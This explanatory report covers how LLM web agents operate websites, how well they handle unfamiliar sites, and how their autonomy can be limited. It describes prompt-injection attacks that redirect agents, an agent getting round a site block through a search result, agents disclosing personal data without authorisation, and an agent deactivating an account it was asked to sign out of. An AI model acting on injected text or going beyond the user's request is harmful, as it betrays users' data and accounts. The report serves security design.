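# Generality and limits on autonomy in LLM agents that operate websites

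## What web agents do and what is required of them

A web agent is a language-model system that completes a user's task by observing web pages and acting on them through a browser. The user describes the task in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or returning a pair of shoes, and the agent clicks, types and moves between pages on sites built for human visitors. A chatbot that only looks up and summarises pages is not a web agent in this sense. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee et al., 2026) makes the same distinction.

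Web agents are now ordinary consumer products. In August 2026 Anthropic opened its browser extension to every paid plan (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). According to the announcement, the main reason to use such an agent is that many workplace tools, such as internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, have no connection for outside software, and an agent that can use a web page does not need one. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT extension for Chrome similar powers over the user's open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*).

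Because web agents can work wherever a person can, they can also do damage there. Setting a precise limit on an agent usually requires knowing what a particular button on a particular site does.

### The agent loop

Nearly all web agents repeat the same cycle, which Ersoy and colleagues call observe, plan and act. Google's *Computer use*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, gives a concrete example.

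The application that runs the agent first sends the model the user's task and a screenshot of the browser window. The model returns a proposed action with a short note of its purpose. The action might be a click at position 450 across and 120 down on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction. Google's service may label the proposal as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. If the action can go ahead, ordinary code converts the grid position into pixels (648 across and 108 down in a window of 1440 by 900) and passes the click to Playwright, a software library that controls browsers. The code waits for the page to load, then sends the model a new screenshot and the page's address. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete or something halts it.

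The model proposes each action and other software carries it out in the browser, so a developer can insert a check, a refusal or a question to the user between the two steps in every cycle.

Besides screenshots, an agent can receive a page's HTML code, usually in a compressed form, or its accessibility tree, a compact description of the page's controls and text, which browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software. In an example from Playwright's *Snapshots*, the snapshot of a to-do list is a dozen or so lines of text, including a heading, a text box with the reference e5, and a checkbox with the reference e10. To tick the box, the model names e10 and doesn't have to guess at coordinates. The references stay valid only until the page changes. After that, a call that uses an old reference fails, and the agent has to take a new snapshot.

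According to Playwright, these text snapshots are cheaper, faster and more exact than screenshots. But a map, a drawing canvas or an unlabelled gear icon may not appear in the tree in any usable form, and Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends screenshots for these. According to *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of how an agent's components affect its security, early agents typically worked from page code or accessibility trees on simplified tasks, and models that also handle images have since helped move agents towards realistic sites.

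Web agents have a short list of actions: click, type, scroll, drag, go to an address, go back, wait, and a few similar ones. The list has no separate action for buying or deleting. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *ceLLMate* that the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. This semantic gap between an action and its effect is the main obstacle for limits that use no knowledge of the website.

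### Acting with the user's logins

Most useful tasks need an account, so Anthropic's extension works with the user's existing logins. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* likewise describes ChatGPT working in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user is already signed in. The permissions that Chrome may request for OpenAI's extension include reading and changing all the user's data on all websites, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. OpenAI adds its own controls, and by default the agent asks before it uses each new site.

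Once the agent is on a site, the site's server receives the same session cookies whether the person or the agent clicks, so by default the agent can do whatever the account can do, however small the task. Security researchers call this ambient authority. A separate browser can reduce it. OpenAI offers a browser inside its desktop app that keeps its own state, and a cloud browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that in the cloud browser, the user signs in separately and the service keeps the session's cookies but not the password. These browsers reduce the number of accounts the agent can reach, but they don't limit what it can do inside an account that the task needs.

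When agents have that authority, their ordinary mistakes cost money. Ersoy and colleagues built four test websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, and ran six agents on them. One example is a pop-up with a large button for a free trial that later charges the stored card, and a tiny "x" to close it. Another is a shop that adds a warranty to the cart without being asked. When a page contained a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The models in that experiment (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are old, and the figure for current ones may be quite different. But the agents that completed more tasks were also the most susceptible, so greater competence may not solve the problem.

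Personal data can leak in a similar way. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants to return a product and supplies only the item's name, the purchase date and the reason. If the return form requires more, the agent can leave the field blank and risk failing, or search the order history and payment records, which the login lets it access. Across three agent frameworks and six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. The forms had helper text that encouraged extra detail, but no planted hidden instructions.

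Prompt injection is text in content the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Attackers plant it to redirect the agent while it holds the user's authority. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's own automated attacker found in Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since moved to shut down. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive and never wrote the reply. This can happen even if the user never visits a disreputable site, because an attacker can write a product review on Amazon or send an email.

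Logins also weaken the same-origin policy, a long-standing browser protection. Under this policy, a page from one origin (the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address) cannot read or change a page from another, so a malicious site in one tab cannot read the bank's page in the next. An agent with access to both pages can copy text from one to the other. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers and extensions with built-in agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They demonstrated cross-origin data theft on Atlas and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for it. They conclude that the policy in such products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

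Agents have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that, among attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the later Opus 5 without further safeguards. With Anthropic's additional screening, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. These tests used attacks that Anthropic's testers already had, and attackers adapt. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Even a very low success rate matters when a single attack can empty an inbox or a bank account.

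The traditional approach in computer security is least privilege: give a program only the permissions its present task needs, so that a mistake or an attack can do less damage. Kim et al. (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, count it among the basic principles for securing agents. It is awkward to apply to web agents. An Android app's developer picks its permissions in advance from the set that Android's makers defined. Meng and colleagues point out that a web agent has no such developer, so the only guide to what it needs is a sentence from the user. Writing the principle into the agent's instructions is easy but works badly. When Cheong and colleagues tried it, the task success rate fell to 30%, and the agents still disclosed information without authorisation in 77% of the tasks they completed.

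### Six requirements

A good web agent would have to meet at least the following demands.

- It should work on websites it has never seen. How often agents manage this is the subject of the next section.
- It should survive changes to a page, both the small ones during a task (a pop-up, a list that reloads) and the redesign that moves the checkout button six months later.
- It should do only what the user asked, which rules out the warranty and the surplus form fields.
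- It should stop before consequential steps. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Users can also write the stop into the task themselves: one of OpenAI's sample prompts, which Rijo reproduces, has ChatGPT fill out a registration form and "stop before submitting".
- It should interrupt the user rarely. Kim et al., writing about coding agents, warn of decision fatigue when people have to authorise too much, and the concern carries over to a browser task with dozens of clicks.
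- It should keep cost and delay acceptable. Every cycle sends a page to a model and waits for an answer. Google's sample code adds a fixed one-second pause after each action, besides the time the page takes to load. *Web$hell* (2026), a proposal for a common interface between agents and websites, treats repeated interpretation of pages as one of the main things to reduce.

Progress on one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. Claude in Chrome used to need approval for every action. It can now run with a classifier, a separate model that checks each action against the user's request, so the user sees fewer prompts. Anthropic notes that this mode uses up more of the user's usage limit than the others. For work that involves money, important files or messages in the user's name, Anthropic still advises people to supervise the agent closely and review what it does, or to go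 back to manual approval.

### A coffee maker for under $50

A capable agent can attempt the instruction "buy a coffee maker on Amazon if the total is under $50", which combines two prompts that Meng and colleagues use separately, without any preparation. The agent searches, picks a machine, puts it in the cart, opens the checkout page, reads the total and, if it is under $50, places the order. The user can undo nearly everything until the last click, which spends money.

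Banning this agent from making purchases would be safe but would make the task impossible. Restricting it to Amazon's website keeps it away from the user's bank and email, but leaves the whole Amazon account open, including the order history, the saved addresses and any number of further purchases. Requiring approval before the order would catch most errors, but the user would have to come back and check the total, which they presumably wrote the condition into the request to avoid.

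The developer could instead trust the model to check the price. Then nothing enforces the limit if the model misreads the page, mistakes the price before delivery for the total, or follows an instruction in a product review. Software outside the model could enforce the limit, but only if it can recognise the request that places an order on Amazon and find the final total on the page. Somebody has to supply those details for each shop and correct them when the shop changes its checkout.

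Even a perfectly enforced $50 limit would not guarantee that the agent does only what the user asked. Suppose the machine costs $42 and the shop adds a $6 warranty. The $48 total is within the limit, but the user has bought a warranty they didn't ask for.

### Generality, adaptation and restriction

Generality is an agent's ability to complete tasks on websites without any preparation specific to those sites. Per-site adaptation is preparation for one website, such as demonstrations, learned skills, special interfaces, labels for its buttons, or rules. An autonomy restriction limits what the agent may see or do without a person's approval.

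An agent's generality is the range of sites it can handle, which is separate from the range of actions it is allowed to take. In Chat mode, OpenAI's Chrome extension gathers information from any tabs the user has open but does not operate them. It can compare couches from three shops it has never encountered, but it cannot order one. In Work mode, it can also fill out forms and send messages. Conversely, a company's administrators can limit Claude in Chrome to a list of approved domains, but it can still use its full set of clicks and keystrokes on those sites.

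Crude restrictions like these work well across different sites, but they can make an agent much less useful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the most restrictive products gave the agent only limited information about a page, in a fixed format, which in their view severely limits what it can do for the user. A finer restriction, such as permission to place one order below a certain price, would let the agent finish the task, but it has to be adapted to each site even when the agent itself does not. The necessary knowledge of each site might come from the site operator, the agent's developer, the user, or a model that guesses what a button does when it reaches the page. Only guessing requires no work in advance, but it is also the most vulnerable to text an attacker has written on the page.

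## Working on unfamiliar websites and adapting to particular ones

A general agent can operate a website without prepared knowledge of it because websites resemble one another. Nearly all have a navigation bar, a search box, lists of results, forms and drop-down menus, and their HTML marks these parts with much the same tags. A developer can write one procedure for forms and another for long lists, and run both on a site the team has never visited. But the agent still won't know details specific to that site, such as where a shop keeps its return form, or whether a privacy setting takes effect immediately or only after a click on "Save changes".

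### One design for many sites

The agent in *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) divides each page into sections instead of giving the model the whole page at every turn. Ordinary code walks down the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's HTML, and stops dividing when it reaches a piece that is small enough or a tag that marks a natural group, such as a form, a table or a navigation bar. It combines four or more neighbouring elements of the same type into a single list. This step uses no model, so the same page always yields the same sections. A model then writes a one-sentence summary of each section. Hwang and colleagues call the sections and their summaries PageMem.

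The agent reads a page in three steps. First, it reads only the summaries and picks the sections that seem relevant. Then it reads those sections in full and extracts the information relevant to the task, going through long lists in batches of 25 items and stopping early if it has found enough. Finally, it writes one paragraph about the page and chooses its next action based on that paragraph and a numbered list of options. For the coffee maker, it would skip the footer and the newsletter box, open the list of products and read the prices.

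WebChallenger also groups actions into larger units. Choosing from a drop-down menu usually takes an agent two full turns of the loop, one to open the menu and one to click an option. WebChallenger does this in one compound action: code clicks the menu, compares the section before and after to find the new options, asks the model to pick one by number, and clicks it. For a form, the model picks the fields to fill and supplies their values, code looks for required fields that are still empty or that the site has marked as invalid, and the model reviews the result before submitting, editing or leaving the form. Steps that change only part of the current page are combined into one compound action, while a step that opens a new page remains a separate decision. Because submission happens inside the form routine, anyone who wants to restrict such an agent has to check submissions there as well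 as in the outer loop.

With a 32-billion-parameter open model and no extra training, WebChallenger completed 56.3% of the tasks in WebArena (812 tasks on simulated copies of common kinds of site), 70.9% in WorkArena (330 tasks in enterprise software) and 51.0% in Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on 136 real websites). On a subset of 165 WebArena tasks, it scored 58.8%, while the same model in a minimal agent scored 19.4%. Most of its ability on these tasks therefore comes from the software around the model. Removing the three-step reading caused the largest drop in the score, 17.6 points, and removing compound actions lowered it by 9.7 points. Replacing the model with GPT-5 raised the score to 68.7%. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks*, a list of published results, already included an agent with a higher WebArena score, 71.2%, in January 2026.

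The scores also don't cleanly measure generality, because WebChallenger explored every benchmark website once before the tests. Starting from the home page, code clicks each distinct control, records whether it opens a new page or unfolds a menu, and goes back. On the simulated sites it could try up to 75 controls per page and 500 pages, for at most 12 hours. On the live sites it went only one level below the home page and stopped after an hour. The agent then used the saved map for bookmarks and to know what each menu contains. This is adaptation to each site, even though it is fully automated. Without the map, the score on the subset fell by 7.6 points, to 51.2%. The score fell most on the shopping site (from 56.5% to 43.4%) and on GitLab, a site for software projects (from 65.5% to 53.1%). Removing the map made no difference on the forum and slightly improved the score on the map site.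 These per-site figures are rough, because each site had only 21 to 46 tasks.

The exploration skips links to other sites, login links, and buttons that might change something. It recognises such buttons by their HTML type or by words such as "delete", "remove" and "save", so it would presumably fail to filter out an unlabelled bin icon. Because it skips these buttons, the finished map doesn't show what happens after a click on "Delete" or "Place order", the effects most important to predict when restricting an agent.

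### Scores on live websites

Online-Mind2Web is the usual test of agents on real sites, and the best agents now complete nearly all of its tasks. Browser Use, an open-source agent, scored 30% with GPT-4o. By April 2026 the same organisation's commercial service had reached 97.0%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0%, according to *Online-Mind2Web*, Steel.dev's leaderboard of published results. Blink, a newer commercial agent, completed all 300 tasks in a run judged by the company Careerflow, which had more than one human reviewer look at each task.

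These scores depend heavily on the judge. The OSU NLP Group, which built the benchmark, offers an automatic judge called WebJudge that agrees with people on 85.7% of runs, but an agent's score can still differ between the two. Steel.dev lists an agent called Navigator at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge, while Claude 4.5 scored 55.0% with human judges and 59.3% with WebJudge. Scores also depend on the surrounding agent. On a separate Princeton-run version of the leaderboard, which Steel.dev also tracks, the top score in March 2026 was only 42.33%, for GPT-5 inside an older agent called SeeAct.

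A near-perfect score on 136 popular websites is also weak evidence of how well an agent will do on the many less familiar ones. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites, including specialist ones for finance, manufacturing and public services, and prevented the agents from using a search engine as a shortcut. On the basic tasks, which only require the agent to reach the right page with the right filters set, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 37.1% of the time and Claude 4.5 28.1%. These rates are slightly more than half of the 69.0% and 55.0% that Google's and Anthropic's models of that generation had scored on Online-Mind2Web with human judges. Not all of the gap is due to unfamiliarity, because the tasks differ as well as the sites.

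Dong and colleagues also set 100 harder tasks, which require the agent to reach the page and return the correct information from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 21% of them and Claude 4.5 completed 16%. By October 2026 an agent based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 had reached 28%, according to the leaderboard in *WebFovea* (2026). The strongest models of late 2026 can probably do better. Still, a developer who sees 97% on a leaderboard shouldn't expect a similar success rate on a regional tax portal.

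### Where general agents fail

Agents may struggle on unfamiliar websites because they see only the current page. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that agents can already click and type well enough but don't know where to go or when to stop. They can't see the site's structure, the reliable starting points or the signs that a task is complete, so they try plausible pages, wander among search results, or stop too early.

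In Dong and colleagues' harder tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page 43% of the time but gave the right answer only 21% of the time, so it failed about half the time even after finding the right page.

The clearest evidence about failures after an agent reaches its destination comes from *WebSP-Eval* (Viswanathan Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, 2026). The study gave eight models 200 tasks on 28 live websites, mostly inside a logged-in account. A cautious user might delegate such tasks, which included refusing cookies, ending old sessions and making a profile private. A browser extension put each account into the same starting state before every attempt.

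Gemini 3 Pro completed 82.5% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for second with 61%, and GPT-5.1 completed 44%. Agents often got the setting wrong even when given directions to the right settings page. The directions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by only two points and GPT-5.1's by ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with them.

Toggles, the switches that turn a setting on or off, caused many of the failures. Of the 98 tasks that involved a toggle, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each failed 49 because of the toggle itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45, and Gemini 3 Pro failed 18. Links and ordinary buttons caused far fewer failures relative to how often they appeared. Toggles are harder because the effect of a click depends on the current setting. Clicking a toggle to stop a site from sharing data will turn sharing back on if it was already off. A perfect label for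 the button would not close this kind of semantic gap.

The researchers tested this directly by running each of 62 tasks twice, once with the relevant settings on and once with them off. Most tasks asked the agent to turn something off, so in many runs the agent only had to check the setting and leave it alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 tasks only when the settings began on, and 8 only when they began off. It and several other models tended to click something whether or not anything needed changing. Gemini 3 Pro handled both starting states correctly in 47 of the 62 tasks.

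Some failures depended on how a particular site worked. On Steam, a games shop, Gemini 3 Pro correctly switched off two communication settings but didn't scroll down to "Save Changes", so the site discarded both changes. On Duolingo, Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to make a profile private but instead completed a beginner's French lesson. The most serious case was on Pinterest, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to sign out but deactivated the account instead.

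Repeated attempts at the same task gave different results. Viswanathan Ramesh and colleagues reran every task that a model had failed, along with a sample of those it had passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90% of these tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 51% all three times. The 51% figure would be higher across the whole benchmark, because the selection leans towards hard tasks. It is still the relevant figure for a privacy setting, because a user who asks once gets one attempt.

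### Manuals, demonstrations and training

If a general agent fails on a site, the simplest way to tell it how the site works is to write instructions. For part of their benchmark, Dong and colleagues prepared an operating manual for each task. Agents first attempted the task, annotators corrected the runs that kept failing and removed unnecessary steps, and a language model turned the corrected run into a manual. The agent then received the manual as text along with the task.

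Manuals raised the success rate by 8.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.4 for Claude 4.5. These gains are surprisingly small, because each manual came from a correct run and so should have contained everything the agent needed to know about the route. Even with manuals, the best agent succeeded only 45.2% of the time, which suggests that agents fail mainly for reasons other than not knowing where to go. A manual doesn't transfer to another site, and when the site changes, someone has to repeat at least part of the work. But a person can read a manual, notice that it is out of date and correct a sentence, which is harder with the methods that follow.

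An agent can also be given a demonstration of how to use a site instead of a description. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2025) recorded a person completing one task on a site as a sequence of screenshots, each stored with the page's main HTML elements and the action the person chose. For GPT-4o, a commercial model, they put one recording into the prompt and gave the agent other tasks on the same site. For CogAgent, an open model that they could retrain, they used two demonstrations and meta-learning. On each of dozens of websites, the model trained briefly on two tasks and then attempted others, and the training procedure adjusted its starting weights so that the next brief training would work better. After this preparation, training on two demonstrations from a new site was enough to change the model's behaviour.

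Demonstrations raised the success rate by 3.36 to 7.21 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives these figures with per cent signs, but they are absolute increases. The relative increases are 21% to 66%, which are large because the starting point was so low. Without a demonstration, the GPT-4o agent completed 15.83% of tasks on unfamiliar websites, tested on saved copies of pages. Current agents start much higher, so one demonstration might not add seven points to their success rate.

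Demonstrations transferred to some extent. In one test, Verma and colleagues used a demonstration of a single task from a domain (a group of related websites) for the domain's other tasks. A second demonstration on the same site helps less than the first, and longer prompts cost more. A recording in the prompt is only a hint, since the agent still looks at the live page and chooses its own actions. If the site were redesigned, the recording would probably mislead the agent a little but wouldn't stop it from acting.

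Training on recorded workflows puts the knowledge into the model's weights. An early example is ScribeAgent (2024), which Hwang and colleagues list at 53.0% on WebArena with GPT-4o as its planner. WebChallenger scored higher without training. Training still clearly helps small open models, however. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that training on about 20,000 browser sessions raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 29.33% to 38.00%, as graded by an automatic judge.

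Whether training on recorded sessions counts as per-site adaptation depends on which sites the recordings cover. Sessions from thousands of sites improve the agent across websites generally, while sessions from one company's expenses system mainly teach it that system. In both cases, nobody can inspect the weights to find what the model has learned about a particular checkout page, or delete that information when the page changes. Updating the model requires new recordings and another round of training.

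### Skills learned from a site

In much recent work, agents prepare themselves for a site by exploring it or practising tasks on it. The agent keeps its successful runs and turns them into reusable skills. In Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a skill is a plain-language routine added to the prompt. SkillWeaver stores programs that the agent can call with one command. WALT builds tools from the site's existing functions, such as search or filters. Developers can also write such interfaces by hand, and some sites publish their own.

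He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, tested several of these methods on the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, so the gains are easy to compare. The best agent without memory completed 16.8% of WebArena tasks, compared with 24.3% for AWM, 29.1% for SkillWeaver and 42.7% for SCAFFOLD, their own successor to these methods. These gains are much bigger than those from a manual or a single demonstration, but a weak model has more room to improve, and every method had five rounds of practice first.

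A SCAFFOLD skill has a name and parameters, as in `filter_results(query, sort_by, max_price)`, along with a description, a short program, a condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold afterwards. The system creates a skill only if at least two successful runs support it, and keeps it only if it also works on a held-out example. Skills can call other skills, so a routine for booking a flight can use one for searching dates and another for filling in passenger details. The system periodically merges duplicates and removes unused skills, which kept the library at about 181 skills instead of about 470. It then retrains the model on the successful runs. Without this retraining, the WebArena score was much lower, at 34.7%.

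The programs in SkillWeaver refer to page elements by fixed technical names, while those in SCAFFOLD use descriptions such as "the search input", and a small vision model finds the matching element when the skill runs. This helps SCAFFOLD's skills transfer much better to other sites. When He and colleagues let each system learn on one live website and then tested it on another, SCAFFOLD completed 35.9% of tasks on average and SkillWeaver 16.6%. Skills from Amazon helped on the job site ZipRecruiter because both involve searching, filtering, selecting and confirming. SCAFFOLD completed only 27% to 31% of tasks when one of the two sites was GitHub, where discussions of code have little in common with shopping. The agent can reuse a procedure on a new site, but it still has to learn the details specific to that site.

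*WebXSkill* (2026) lets an agent either run a skill as code or read it as step-by-step guidance, and finds that the guidance works on other websites but fixed scripts do not. PolySkill separates the goal of a skill, such as adding an item to a cart, from the way each site carries it out. *Beyond Domains* (2026) focuses on finding the right existing skill for a new kind of site and matching it to the page.

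Learning on live sites is difficult in practice. WebXSkill notes that SkillWeaver and WALT have released no skills for live websites, and that their methods, which involve heavy exploration or reverse-engineering a site, are not feasible for online services. A research team can let an agent try every button on its own copy of a shop and then reset the copy, but an agent that practises checking out on the real shop places real orders. SCAFFOLD also requires a way to tell which practice runs succeeded. WebArena includes a program that checks this. On an ordinary site, another model would have to judge, which lowered the score by about 2.5 points in He and colleagues' tests.

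### When the site changes

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) tested what happens to learned skills after an update. They let four methods learn skills on one version each of GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress, then gave the agents the same tasks on a different version or visual theme. In the hardest condition, pop-ups also blocked the page until the agent dealt with them. One of the methods, ASI, stores skills as programs, much like SkillWeaver. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three inexpensive models.

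| Method | Original version | Changed version | Changed version with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 19.1% |

SkillWeaver lost about half of its successes on the new version, which fits what He and colleagues found about its fixed element names. WALT lost the least. Pop-ups hurt performance more than the new version did. They also hurt it on the original version, where ASI fell from 53.7% to 24.4%.

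Chen and colleagues read these results as evidence that learned skills stop being executable, but by their own figures this seems to explain only a small part of the fall. On the changed version, ASI called a learned skill about once in every ten tasks, and roughly 14% of those calls failed. Even if every failed call ruined its task, that would account for only one to two points of the nearly twelve-point fall. The agent had made nearly twice as many calls on the original version, so it may also have done worse on some tasks because it no longer found a skill to call. But much of the loss must come from the agent's ordinary clicking, which also got worse on the changed version. The comparison doesn't include an agent without skills, so it can't establish how much.

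Their remedy supports this reading. They kept ASI's library unchanged and added a step in which the agent proposes up to two actions, either skills or ordinary clicks, checks which of them the current page allows, and then chooses. In a separate set of runs with GPT-5 mini, this raised the average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%, with the largest gain on the original version with pop-ups, from 26.7% to 33.2%. The step uses no new knowledge of the site, so checking the current page made up for some of the usefulness the old knowledge had lost.

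He et al. report much milder effects. When they shuffled the technical names of page elements at every load, SCAFFOLD lost 2.1 points and SkillWeaver lost 4.4. Both lost less than that after a week's wait. But renaming elements changes a site far less than replacing one version of a shop with another, and a simulated site changes little in a week, so these figures don't show that SCAFFOLD would keep working after a real redesign. It does have a way to detect one, since it retries a skill if the expected result doesn't appear and suspends any skill whose recent success rate drops below 60%.

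### When adaptation pays

All of these methods cost something in advance, and a simple rule shows when the cost is worth bearing. Suppose an agent will attempt *n* tasks on a site, each success is worth *v*, and adaptation raises the probability of success by Δ*p*. The adaptation then brings in *n* · *v* · Δ*p* over its lifetime. If it costs *C* to set up and *M* to keep working, it pays when

*n* · *v* · Δ*p* > *C* + *M*.

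Suppose, hypothetically, that a completed task is worth $2, adaptation raises the success rate by ten percentage points (Δ*p* = 0.10), and set-up and upkeep together cost $400. Adaptation then gains an average of 20 cents per task, so it breaks even at 2,000 tasks. A person who returns two parcels a month will never reach that number, but an office that enters 40 invoices a day into a supplier's portal will reach it in 50 working days.

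The number *n* counts only the tasks that come before the adaptation stops working. If a site redesign breaks the skills after six months, the office needs to run those 2,000 tasks within that time, or about 11 a day. Adaptation also becomes less attractive as general agents improve. An agent that already succeeds 98% of the time can improve by at most two percentage points, so with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises to at least 10,000 tasks.

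Automatic exploration makes *C* very small. WebChallenger used about 50 million tokens to explore all of its roughly 140 benchmark websites. Hwang and colleagues give a price of about 3 cents per 270,000 tokens for running their tasks through a commercial service. At that price, the exploration comes to less than $6 in total, or around 4 cents a site. If the 7.6-point gain they measured on simulated sites held on live ones, a map would pay for itself with the first $2 task. By contrast, a full SCAFFOLD run on WebArena took nearly 36 hours on eight high-end graphics processors and covered only a few sites.

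Adaptation can also reduce the tokens and time each task takes. In tests by He and colleagues, a successful task took 79,000 tokens and 61 seconds with SCAFFOLD, compared with 224,000 tokens and 102 seconds with a basic agent. If adaptation saves *s* per task, the rule becomes *n* · (*v* · Δ*p* + *s*) > *C* + *M*. If the office in the example also saved 20 cents a task on model fees, it would need 1,000 tasks instead of 2,000.

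The rule still counts every failure as worth nothing, but some failures, such as a deactivated account or an unwanted order, leave the user worse off than if the agent had never started. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that knowledge of one site prevents one $500 mistake in every thousand tasks. That saves 50 cents a task, which is more than the extra successes bring in, and would cover the $400 after 800 tasks even if the agent completed no more of them than before.

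## Limits that need no knowledge of the website

A developer who wants one limit for every website has to state it in terms that all websites share. A rule about the agent's own actions, such as clicks, could meet this requirement, but it would do little to control their effects because of the semantic gap. Meng and colleagues imagine a rule that lets an agent click only at the point 246 across and 1023 down. What lies at that point depends on the site, the state of the page and the screen's resolution.

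Filtering actions also fails because an agent can usually reach the same page in several ways. Meng and colleagues analyse an attack on Operator, an early OpenAI agent. The user asked it to investigate a GitHub issue, which anyone can post to a public project. In the issue, an attacker told the agent to fetch the private email address from the user's account on the forum Hacker News and pass it to the attacker's site. When the researchers blocked another agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the forum on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A developer could block that route too, but could never list all the others.

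Agents that call named functions are easier to restrict than web agents. If an email agent has separate functions for reading and deleting, the developer can leave out the delete function. A web agent does both by clicking, so limits that work on any site have to rely on other information available to the browser, such as which site is open or where a piece of text came from.

### Fewer browser tools

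Developers can limit what an agent does on any website by removing enough of its tools. An agent that can only read the current page cannot place an order anywhere. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox had more limited powers and stronger security than the others they tested. They warned particularly about Claude for Chrome, which could insert its own JavaScript into pages. Some of the products also let the agent read masked input such as passwords. Few ordinary tasks require inserting JavaScript or reading masked input, so removing these abilities should make an agent only slightly less useful.

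Removing clicks limits the agent far more, because it needs them both to open a product page and to buy the product. Even an agent that only reads pages and opens web addresses can leak data, since an address can contain text. An injected instruction could make it open a link to the attacker's site that contains the user's email address.

In November 2026 Google engineers proposed building such permissions into the browser by extending WebDriver BiDi, which W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) defines as a protocol for controlling browsers remotely. The agent would work in a restricted session and need permission before it navigates, clicks or runs scripts, according to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026). A user could let it browse a shop but block it from an external payment site, and could withdraw permission partway through a task. The proposal is still a prototype,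 and it does not close the semantic gap because it does not identify what each button is for. An agent with permission to click on a site could therefore still press "delete", according to IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026).

### Lists of permitted sites

A domain list names the sites on which an agent may or may not act. Chrome's built-in agent, auto browse, supports both kinds of list, with one policy for allowed addresses and another for blocked ones (Google, *Gemini in Chrome*, a guide for administrators). Google launched auto browse in January 2026 and extended it in December to subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

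The administrator has to know which sites the work involves, but nothing about their buttons, and the list stays valid when a site changes its design. In the GitHub attack, a list containing only GitHub would have kept the agent away from Hacker News and the attacker's site. This would be true whether the agent typed an address or clicked a search result, provided the browser checked every page it loaded.

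But a list of allowed sites also removes much of the agent's generality. An agent that can handle thousands of shops can use only the ones on the list, and a task such as finding a local plumber may lead to a site nobody added. A list of blocked sites keeps the generality but protects only accounts on the sites that somebody remembered to include.

Neither kind limits what the agent does on a permitted site. The attacker who wrote the GitHub issue could, for example, have asked the agent to post text from a private project in a public GitHub comment.

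### Agent Origin Sets

Google's solution is to draw up a new list for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this design, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read pages from both read-only and read-writable origins, but it may click and type only on the read-writable ones. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable.

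The agent's main model proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. This function never sees untrusted page content, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly through a web page. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a model checks its relevance before Chrome opens the page. Chrome also allows addresses that the model has composed only if they are known public ones, so that the agent can't hide private data in a link. Chrome hides from the model any frame (a separate document embedded in the page, often an advertisement) whose origin is outside the allowed sets.

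A model uses the user's request to decide which origins are relevant, so nobody has to prepare anything for a particular site. The sets limit where stolen data can come from and where it can go. If the grocery task doesn't involve the user's bank, an injected instruction on the recipe site can't send the agent there. But the design allows data from any readable origin to reach any writable one. If a task needs both the bank and the shop, the sets alone won't stop the agent from copying an account balance into the shop's contact form.

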